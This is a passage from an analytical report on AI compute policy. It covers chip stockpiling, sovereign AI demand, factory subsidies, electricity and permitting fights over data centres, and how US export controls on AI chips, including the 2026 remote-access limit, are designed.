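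Chinese companies have done this repeatedly. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 of Nvidia's A800 chips for $1 billion, and another $4 billion of chips for delivery in 2024. The A800 was a slowed-down chip that Nvidia made to comply with American export limits. The United States tightened those limits to cover the A800 in October 2023, before the 2024 deliveries could begin, so ordering early did not protect that part of the purchase.

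Memory was easier to stockpile. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had built up 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung, before American restrictions cut off the supply. That would be enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

The evidence on the H20, Nvidia's later export model, is more mixed. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, just before the United States began to require a licence for them. Fear of a ban was probably one reason, but many firms also wanted chips to run a very popular model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January.

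Buyers also order early for reasons unrelated to export rules. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, mainly because it signed multiyear deals for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The worldwide shortage of memory is enough to explain those deals. An increase in orders is better evidence that buyers are anticipating a rule when the increase is limited to the country and products the rule is likely to cover.

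### From announcements to chips

To estimate the policy share of demand, an official can use this formula:

policy share = committed chips × (1 − share that buyers would have bought anyway) ÷ chips produced in a year.

Committed chips are those in signed orders. Announcements often include many more chips. In October 2025 Nvidia said that South Korea would deploy over 260,000 of its chips, but the government's programme accounted for at most 50,000. Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver were to buy the rest, and had commercial reasons to do so. Where a programme announces only a budget, the official has to subtract the cost of buildings, electricity and staff, then divide the remainder by the price of a chip.

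The share of purchases that would have happened anyway is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can observe what buyers would have done without the policy. Useful evidence includes orders that the same buyer placed before the programme began, purchases by similar companies in countries without one, and cloud contracts that the new machines replace. Without such evidence, a range is better than a single guess.

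Aleria's order, for example, has a committed total of 8,640 + 2,016 = 10,656 chips. The high case also includes the planned expansion to 16,000 in the United States, for a total of 18,016. Some of Aleria's customers would have rented from foreign clouds instead, so the table assumes that between a quarter and three-quarters of the chips would have been bought anyway.

NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, or about $430 billion a year at that rate. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network, that implies annual output of about 8.6 million chips. The table treats Aleria's chips as if they all arrived in one year.

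| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips counted | 10,656 | 10,656 | 18,016 |
| Share bought anyway (assumed) | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Additional chips | 2,664 | 5,328 | 13,512 |
| Share of Nvidia's annual output | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.16% |

The estimate is small under any reasonable assumptions. If each chip brought in $100,000 instead, Nvidia's output would be half as large, and the high case would still be only about 0.3%. By comparison, Amazon agreed in August to install another 2 million Nvidia chips during 2027 and 2028, or about a million a year.

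Together, many such programmes can make up a sizeable share of demand. Nvidia's sovereign AI sales more than tripled to over $30 billion in its financial year to January 2026, according to New Kerala's *NVIDIA CEO*, or about 15% of its data-centre revenue of $194 billion. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reports that these sales more than tripled again in the quarter to October, presumably compared with a year earlier, while total data-centre revenue rose by 110%. If sovereign AI's share was also 15% in the earlier quarter, it would have reached at least 21%.

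This figure has to be discounted heavily to estimate the effect of policy. Nvidia decides which sales to call sovereign, and it has named customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main source of growth. Some of them may be private companies that would have bought chips anyway. The Netherlands, for example, is home to Nebius, a commercial cloud company. If half of these sales happened only because of policy, that half would make up roughly a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre sales. This estimate leaves out chips from other makers, but it is far more than the tax write-off is likely to add.

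An extra tenth of demand is enough to affect all other buyers. In the previous section's example with fixed supply, 10% more demand raised the market price by 20%. If Nvidia keeps its prices below that level, other buyers wait longer instead. Constellation Research's *Nvidia Q4 shines, sees strong hyperscaler, enterprise demand* reports that Kress expects sovereign sales to grow at least as fast as the whole market over the long run, though she speaks for the company that sells the chips.

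### The dispute over sovereign AI

Supporters of sovereign AI want hospitals, banks and ministries to be able to keep using AI if a foreign government or company turns hostile. They also want models that work well in local languages and follow local law. Nvidia makes this case to governments and recommends that they build locally owned "AI factories" (Tarre, 2026, *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*). But Eric Leandri, Aleria's chief executive, told The National that about 70% of what people do online needs no sovereign system, and that the effort should go into the sensitive 30%, such as health, finance and government. If he is right, a fairly small national cluster could be enough.

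Brinsa (2026), in *Buying a Data Center Doesn't Make You Sovereign*, objects that many programmes buy local hosting and mistake it for independence. He judges independence by what still runs after a foreign supplier refuses to help. He also notes that HPE and Nvidia, which sell AI infrastructure, have promoted a definition of sovereign AI as owning that infrastructure.

By that test, owning chips gives some protection. A cloud provider can cut off a customer within a day, while chips in a domestic data centre keep working until they break or become obsolete, as long as their software can run without permission from abroad. A country could use those years to find another supplier. Owning chips gives much less protection when they are abroad, like Aleria's cluster in the United States, which American courts and officials can reach.

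Ownership also gives a government some bargaining power over cloud companies, because the government can credibly refuse a bad offer. But it gives no bargaining power over Nvidia, because a country that leaves an American cloud to buy Nvidia's chips directly still depends on Nvidia and on the US government's permission to export them. The American export programme could deepen this dependence, since a full package includes models and security software as well as chips.

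Critics also worry about waste, because every country that builds for its own busiest hour duplicates capacity that others could have shared. A national cluster's value for money depends largely on how much people use it. Suppose a chip costs $50,000 installed and lasts four years. If it is busy 80% of the time, each hour of use costs about $1.80, before electricity and staff. At 20%, it costs about $7.10. Renting at $3 an hour is cheaper unless the buyer would keep the chip busy at least about half the time.

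Some public programmes have fallen well short of that. MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese news outlets, reported in March 2025 that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused, after local governments encouraged a rush of construction. A shortage like the one in 2026 makes a cluster easier to fill if the government lets its operator rent out spare hours, including to foreign customers. A government that reserves the machines for domestic users may find that many of them sit idle.

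## Expanding or holding back supply: chip factories, electricity and permission to build

Governments can affect the supply of compute, as well as the demand for it, by subsidising chip factories, setting the terms on which data centres connect to the electricity grid, and granting or refusing permission to build. These decisions take effect at different speeds. A refusal can stop a project the same day, a grid connection can take years, and a chip plant that wins a subsidy today may not produce much before 2030.

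### Chips, power and buildings must arrive together

The scarcest input limits a data centre just as it limits a chip maker:

running chips = the smallest of: chips delivered; power available ÷ power per chip; places in the building.

A planned site of 100 megawatts could run 40,000 of the newest chips if each one needs 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. At the previous section's assumed price of $50,000 each, those chips would cost $2 billion.

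| What happens | Chips running | What sits idle |
|---|---|---|
| Everything arrives on time | 40,000 | Nothing |
| A memory shortage cuts deliveries to 28,000 chips | 28,000 | 30 megawatts |
| The grid can supply only 60 megawatts | 24,000 | 16,000 chips |
| The county refuses permission | 0 | 40,000 chips, unless another site takes them |

At $3 per chip-hour, an owner who left 40,000 chips in a warehouse for a year would lose about $1 billion in rental income. The owner therefore has a strong reason to find another site or let another buyer take the chips before delivery. When chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, someone with a finished building will want them, so refusing permission to build one data center barely changes the world's total compute. A refusal leaves chips unused only if powered buildings are scarcer than chips.

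A rough comparison suggests neither is plentiful. Nvidia's output, which the previous section put at about 8.6 million chips a year, would need 21.5 gigawatts of new capacity each year. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that the United States alone will add 121 gigawatts between 2027 and 2030, or about 30 gigawatts a year. But ordinary servers and other companies' AI chips need some of that capacity, and Nvidia expects its sales to grow by 70% in 2027.

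### Factory subsidies work slowly

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants, mainly for chip factories, and gave companies a tax credit worth 25% of what they spent on building and equipping them. In 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35%, for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. At that rate, the credit on a $20 billion factory is $7 billion.

In August 2025 the US government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised the company through grants and a defence programme. Taxpayers will gain if Intel recovers, but the deal added no new money for factories.

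TSMC won a $6.6 billion grant for its site in Arizona. It started building there in 2021, began mass production in late 2024 and was making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by October 2025. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging then, so the factory had not relieved the packaging shortage.

Packaging and memory plants are further behind. In December 2024 the Commerce Department finalised awards for a packaging plant that Amkor is building in Arizona and for an SK Hynix plant in Indiana that will package high-bandwidth memory. Both companies later said they expected to start production in 2028, about four years after the awards. On the same schedule, a plant funded by a new grant would not start production until about 2030.

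Lack of money is not the main constraint on these suppliers either. TSMC planned to spend about $55 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, Hindustan Times reports, more than all the CHIPS Act grants together. But that spending had fallen from about half of TSMC's sales in 2022 to a third, so the company could afford to build faster. A grant does little to ease its fear of idle factories, because it reduces what TSMC would lose on an idle factory but not the chance of having one. A government could instead promise to buy the output if demand collapses, but taxpayers would then carry the risk that TSMC has declined to take.

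Subsidies have also disappointed in Europe. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 aimed for 20% of world chip production by 2030, but in 2024 the European Commission forecast a share of only 11.7%. Intel cancelled a German factory in 2025 even though the government had offered it about €10 billion. Japan did better with a TSMC factory in Kumamoto, which went from groundbreaking to production in under three years, though the factory makes older types of chip.

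Some subsidised factories would have been built in another country anyway. Moving production out of Taiwan is valuable to a government that fears a Chinese attack on the island, but it doesn't add to the world's supply of chips.

### Electricity: the queue and the bill

A large data centre has to wait while the grid operator studies whether existing lines and power stations can serve it. In May 2026, very large users needing more than 12 gigawatts in total were waiting in New York, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). That is as much power as 9 million homes use. The power stations meant to supply such users wait in a separate queue. American plants that opened in 2023 had typically asked for a connection about five years earlier.

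Queues exaggerate demand, because a developer can apply in several places and build in only one. Developers have announced 300 gigawatts of American data centres for 2027 to 2030, two and a half times what Rystad Energy expects them to build. Utilities are now making speculative applications expensive. For contracts signed from January 2027, Virginia will require customers to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt in collateral. A serious developer can raise up to $150 million for the 100-megawatt site, but holding places in five queues on those terms would require up to $750 million. Rystad Energy thinks such rules will have a more lasting effect than moratoria.

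Data centres can also shorten the wait by agreeing to switch off when the grid is under strain. A grid has to be big enough for the busiest hours of the year, so a customer who stays off it in those hours needs fewer new lines and power stations. For the 100-megawatt site, 100 hours of interruption a year would cost about $12 million in lost rent, compared with $1 billion for a year's delay. In October 2025 the US Energy Department sent a proposal to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power lines. Under the proposal, which Orrick's *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025) describes, grid-connection studies for flexible users would take 60 days. New users above 20 megawatts would also pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

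Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman, told ENR that the proposal was one of the biggest federal power grabs from the states he had seen in 21 years as a regulator. FERC has since issued orders on flexible service and on data centres that sit beside their own power plants, according to the American Action Forum. FERC also gave grid operators 30 days to explain how they would secure enough generation.

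Developers can avoid some of the wait by building on-site power plants, but they still need permits. About half of the capacity planned in Texas would have such plants. Developers may not save much on grid charges either, since the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) expected new federal rules to make data centres above 50 megawatts pay full transmission charges even when they share a site with a generator.

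The dispute over who pays is about whether a data centre's electricity bills cover the costs it adds. Suppose that serving a data centre adds $100 million a year to a utility's costs, but the standard tariff brings in only $70 million. Other customers pay the remaining $30 million. If the data centre pays $120 million instead, the utility can use the extra $20 million to cut other customers' bills.

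President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 3 December 2026. It bars utilities from passing the extra retail cost of serving a data centre on to other customers, and a data-centre owner who leaves early must still pay any of that cost not yet recovered, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners*. FERC has 90 days to revise its transmission pricing policy and propose a rule, then a year to finish the rule. The new transmission charges may therefore not apply until 2028.

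States may gain more freedom to choose among projects. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains that the September draft would let a state require data centres to build their own power generation, or award grid connections to the projects that offer the most to other customers rather than first come, first served.

Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimate that data centres would pay $55 billion in transmission costs under BAAJA, $35 billion more than under current policy. The extra cost is unlikely to slow down the five largest cloud companies, because spread over a decade it comes to $3.5 billion a year, less than half a per cent of what they are investing annually.

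The act may not save households much either. Cha and Kircher (2026), in *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, argue that it speeds up building but does little or nothing to lower bills. Even a forecast cited by the bill's co-author, Senator Martin Heinrich, puts the saving from the whole act at only $50 to $78 per household a year by 2040, according to Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026).

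### Federal help and local refusal

The federal government has been trying to speed up data-centre construction since at least July 2025, when Executive Order 14318 directed agencies to accelerate permits. BAAJA goes further by shortening environmental reviews, limiting who can sue over them and making it harder for courts to block construction (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Aaron Weiss of the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group critical of the law, told Utah Public Radio that the law gives the administration two years to push through permits on federal public land, including for data centres.

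Most data centres, however, stand on private land, where states, counties and towns decide what can be built. A county can still refuse a data centre even if the new law brings a power line to the area sooner.

Opponents blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data center projects in 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*, which also gives the total as $152 billion. In the first three months of 2026, they blocked or delayed at least 75 more projects worth over $130 billion, and the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, according to Fortune (2026). These totals are a poor measure of lost compute because they count a project at its full value whether opponents stopped it or delayed it by a few months. Some of the projects might never have secured funding or power anyway.

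By March 2026, lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced bills to temporarily ban data centres, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, in April. The bill would have stopped new data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a $550 million data centre project with strong local support, at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. She called a moratorium "appropriate" and would have signed the bill with that exemption, according to the Maine governor's office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*.

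New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centres above 20 megawatts, but in July Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued a narrower executive order. For a year, or until the state finishes new environmental standards, its environmental agency will not issue discretionary permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more unless it had already accepted the application as complete.

Local governments moved faster than states. According to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026), at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction by August. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that developers have sued and several places have already withdrawn or replaced their moratoria. Hood County in Texas dropped its plan for a moratorium after a state senator warned that counties had no power to impose one.

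States are also reconsidering tax breaks for data centres. Texas exempts large data centres from sales tax, and the state comptroller put the cost at $9 billion over six years, according to Mint. Hochul wants to repeal New York's exemption, and Mills, on the day of her veto, signed a law excluding data centres from Maine's business tax incentives. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that 11% of the data-centre bills in the 2026 legislative sessions offered new or larger incentives, down from 32% in an earlier set. Tax breaks mostly influence which state gets a project, so ending them everywhere would probably save states money without greatly reducing the country's compute.

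### What the midterms changed

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. A common choice was a cap on power use, typically 25 megawatts. One Kansas community chose a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports.

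Thomas (2026) calculates in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* that states whose governors or governors-elect back a pause hold 41% of planned American data-centre capacity. Rystad Energy expects pauses to delay only about 3 gigawatts of the 121 it forecasts. The estimates are compatible because Thomas counts everything planned in those states, while Rystad Energy counts only capacity that it expects developers to build and that a pause would delay. About half the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction, and only 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad Energy expects to go ahead still needs approval.

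Texas will matter most. Its environmental regulator stopped issuing data-centre permits in September and resumed on 17 November, two weeks after Governor Greg Abbott lost his seat. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to pause permits again from 19 January until the legislature passes protections. A bill backed by a majority of the state senate would set rules from September 2027 on cooling, water, the grid and tax breaks, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. The Texas grid operator has approved no new large data-centre connections since August, and the state's utility regulator meets on 17 December to discuss next steps.

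Elsewhere, the election has so far produced more promises than laws. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has pledged to pause large projects on her first day, and that legislators there are drafting a moratorium that could last 18 months. In Illinois, a bill on data centres' energy and water use stalled again after the election, and CBS News' *Data center inaction* reports that negotiators hope for new wording by 18 December. By early December, the main law enacted since the election was BAAJA, which speeds up building and makes data centres pay more for it.

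### Can a building limit steer AI?

Some supporters want a moratorium to slow AI itself. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June. Developers could not avoid a national pause by building in another state. AI companies would also have a reason to accept safety laws, because passing them would end the pause.

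But a building limit is an imprecise way to control what companies train. They could keep using their existing data centres, and move chips from serving customers to training if they valued a new model more. They could also train large models at small sites. At 30% utilisation, 40,000 chips with the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's B200 (about 2,250 trillion operations per second) would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in some AI laws, in about 43 days. A 20-megawatt site, the largest that Maine's bill would have allowed, could hold 8,000 of them and reach that threshold in about seven months. The same limit would also stop a new data centre that only stored hospital records.

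Other supporters worry mainly about electricity bills, and evidence supports their concern. Wiseman and McHale (2026) cite the independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, which names data centre growth as the main reason for recent conditions in its market. Making data centres pay for their own connections may not be enough, because heavy demand can also raise the wholesale price of power, which everyone pays. A pause gives electricity supply time to catch up with demand.

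This applies more in some states than in others. City Journal's *New York Has a Data-Center Panic, Not a Policy* blames New York's rising rates largely on state policy, and attributes 5 to 10% of monthly bills to the state's 2019 climate law. New York already charged large new customers to connect to the grid. If state policy is the main cause of the rising rates, the moratorium will have little effect on bills there.

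Digital Realty, which operates data centres, told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment out of the state. The company has an interest in saying so, but its claim is plausible because remote users rarely care where their chips are. Moving gets harder if many states pause at once. Rystad Energy estimates that if the pauses lasted another year, the United States would have about 170 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177, and that most of the delayed capacity would open by the end of 2030.

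That is 4% less capacity. If buildings were the scarcest input and nobody built replacements abroad, rents would rise by about 8%, given the demand elasticity of 0.5 used earlier. Much of the gain would go to companies that already own data centres, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, while start-ups that rent from them would pay more. Because chips are still scarce, the real effect would probably be smaller.

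A longer national pause would restrict supply more, but it would give developers more reason to build in the Gulf or South-East Asia. The United States would have to restrict chip exports as well to prevent that.

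## Designing an export restriction on AI chips

Officials drafting an export restriction have to decide which chips it covers, which buyers and uses it prohibits, and whether renting a chip counts as receiving it. The United States has revised its restrictions several times since October 2022, often because companies had found a legal way around the previous version.

American export law can apply to chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology can be subject to US rules. National Law Review (2026) notes that an advanced AI chip stays subject to them after a foreign company builds it into a server. The rules cover the first export, any later shipment to another country, and any "transfer", which means a change in the chip's user or use within the same foreign country.

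### Which chips

The first rule took effect on 7 October 2022. It covered certain high-performance chips and the computers that contain them, as K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) explains. A chip needed a licence only if its speed reached 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. The link requirement made some sense, because training depends on fast links.

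The restriction covered only chips that reached the thresholds for both arithmetic speed and link speed. Nvidia therefore kept the full arithmetic speed of its A100 and H100, slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Covered by the October 2022 tests? | Covered by the October 2023 tests? |
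|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link test. A data-centre chip now falls in the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP per square millimetre of processor) is at least 5.92.

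The density test stops designers from avoiding the restriction by dividing one powerful chip into several weaker ones. An H100 processor measures 814 square millimetres and has a density of about 19. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the main limit, but would still need a licence because its density would remain about 19.

BIS also created a lower category for chips that come close to these limits. To limit unintended restrictions, it added an exception that lets exporters ship some consumer chips with AI capabilities after notifying the government, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Expands Export Controls on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*.

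Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. This keeps it out of the lower category, which includes chips with a TPP below 2,400 only if their density is at least 3.2. The H20 remained useful for inference because it reads memory faster than the H100, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350.

The next rules therefore targeted memory. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the licence requirement to high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. Since January 2026, the policy for reviewing sales to China has set limits on both TPP and memory speed.

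Companies can design chips to stay within any published limit. Officials can respond by setting the limit well below the chips that concern them, but this blocks many harmless sales. They can instead write to companies individually, as the government did with Nvidia's H20. Such a letter takes effect at once and gives companies no number to design around, but it binds only the company that receives it. Nvidia had also already taken billions of dollars of orders for the H20 when its letter arrived.

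### Which buyers

A restriction can be based on the chip's destination or the buyer's nationality. The 2022 controls on chips were based on destination, which an exporter can check in the shipping papers. A Chinese company could still order chips through a subsidiary in a country the rule did not cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites credible public reporting that Chinese companies did this in a range of countries.

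Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply restricted AI chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the company will use the chips. BIS also added most of the Middle East to the list of controlled destinations, because chips can reach China through third countries.

The headquarters test stops companies from avoiding the restriction by buying through foreign subsidiaries, but it is harder to apply. The seller has to trace a buyer's owners, who may hold it through several layers of companies or sell their stake after the purchase. The test also restricts companies with no military ties. A Chinese carmaker's design office in Germany, for example, needs a licence for the same chips that a German rival can buy freely.

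### Which uses, and whether renting counts

BIS justified the 2022 controls mainly by citing what foreign armed forces and intelligence services might do with AI, such as planning operations, interpreting radar signals and monitoring citizens. A rule that banned these uses but allowed civilian ones would be hard to enforce, because a buyer could switch a chip from recommending videos to analysing satellite images without the seller knowing. American rules instead mostly use the location of the buyer's headquarters as a proxy for how the chips will be used.

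The 2022 rule directly restricted one use, supplying a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a machine with a total speed of at least 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. An outsider can check a definition like this more easily than a military purpose because it describes the machine rather than its owner's intentions.

None of these tests clearly covered a Chinese company that rented chips from someone else. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules. BIS repeated this in 2014. BIS reasoned that the customer receives the results of a calculation, while the machine stays where it is.

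That advice mattered little until Chinese companies lost access to the best chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review (2026), as new data centres there rented computing power to customers in China. Smugglers probably took some of the chips, but a company that could lawfully rent computing power had little reason to smuggle chips.

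BIS first tried a warning, in a policy statement of May 2025 that Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises. BIS told suppliers that if a data centre they served trained models for companies from arms-embargoed countries, they should treat the training as a sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such models could also be added to the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to serve. The statement did not cover ordinary commercial rental.

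### The AI Diffusion Rule: a quota for most of the world

If BIS responds to each new route one country at a time, it will always be too late. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to cover every route at once by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any country and exempting the sales it trusted.

The AI Diffusion Rule put countries into three groups. Companies in the United States and 18 close partners could buy almost without limit. Arms-embargoed countries could buy nothing. Most of the world fell in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and each country in this middle group received a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives 50,000 chips:

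790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000.

At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days, so a country could still have trained a large model under the quota if one operator had held all the chips. The quota would have limited how far the country's whole industry could grow, and this limit would have tightened as the rest of the world's computing power grew. Because the rule counted TPP rather than chips, the same quota would have covered only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

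Buyers had several ways to obtain more than a share of the quota:

- A small buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, about 1,700 advanced chips by a White House estimate that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports.
- A company from the United States or a close partner could apply for "universal" approval, which Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes as a single permission to build data centres anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries. The rule limited how much of its computing power it could place in the middle group.
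- A company from the middle group could apply for "national" approval. If it met the security conditions, it could import over six times its country's whole quota, or more than 300,000 H100s.

The rule also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. Otherwise a thief or a foreign customer could have obtained a model trained on a large cluster without owning the cluster.

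BIS defended the worldwide scope by pointing out that any export of advanced chips carries some risk of theft or diversion, even to an ally with good export controls. It wanted the clusters that train the strongest models to be located in low-risk countries. It also accepted that foreign companies needed large numbers of chips, because they would find uses for AI that American companies would miss.

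Critics thought the quota would hurt American companies and friendly countries more than China. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to the rationing systems of the First World War and warns that companies without special approval would race for their country's quota. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries in the middle group would turn to China for a reliable supplier. That threat was more distant while Huawei could barely meet demand at home, but a government planning data centres for the next decade had reason to consider Chinese suppliers.

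On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to the change of administration and to protests from industry and American partners. The timing is also consistent with the administration wanting bilateral deals. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the president was travelling in the Middle East that week while American executives sought to expand their AI investments abroad. The United States and the UAE signed an AI agreement the same month, and in July 2026 BIS allowed the UAE's government and approved companies to receive AI chips without individual licences.

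Bilateral deals can reward a country that guards its chips well, which a uniform quota can't do. But they take longer to negotiate, and in the meantime most of South-East Asia had neither a quota nor a deal.

The shelved rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licence, so exporters began to ask whether the test had lapsed too. BIS answered a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the test had applied throughout.

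### The limit on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, deals with rented chips directly and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. "Knows" includes being aware of a high probability that the data centre does or will do so. BIS decides each application case by case.

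Dividing 12 million by the TPP of each chip turns the limit into hardware. The third column of the table takes the largest number of chips that stays within the limit and runs them for 90 days at 40% utilisation, in 16-bit arithmetic. For the H100, that is

757 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Training compute in 90 days just below it (FLOP) | Combined memory speed just below it (million gigabytes per second) |
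|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| H200 | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 |
| B200 | 334 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 |
| B300 | 223 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 |

A tenant just below the limit would need about two years to match the estimated training compute of GPT-4, a model from 2023, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. It could still adapt existing models, test new methods or serve a modest number of users. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a small buyer import each year without a licence.

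The limit is set in TPP, so it shares that measure's weaknesses. Under it, a tenant gets about a third less training compute from B300s than from B200s, and a tenant who mainly wants to run finished models does best with H200s.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several of its buildings. BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one. A digital connection is enough to link them. But chips in unconnected data centres do not appear to be added up under the text. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators would have 7,000 chips, with every operator below the limit. It could use them for ten separate experiments. If it networked them to train one large model, the data centres might count as linked.

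Lawyers' summaries leave it unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all customers together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as the amount provided to a single company, while Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) uses the plural "companies". Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would need no licence under the first reading, but the data centre that served them would be well over the limit under the second. Companies can ask BIS to settle such points in comments until 19 January 2027.

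The rule also covers indirect access. For example, a licence may be necessary when a data centre's customer is a Singaporean company that trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies one to it. A chip seller therefore has to ask the data centre about its customers and those customers' owners. If the data centre won't answer, the seller is presumed to know of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

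BIS left out "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to rank products, posts or videos. It reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exclusion applies only if the chips do nothing else and the supplier reports the arrangement. A system that also writes product descriptions would not qualify, since the definition excludes anything that generates new content.

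The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review points out, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could respond by renting chips in Virginia instead of Malaysia. American officials might prefer that, since they can inspect a data centre in Virginia and order it to cut off a customer.

### New destinations and chip designers

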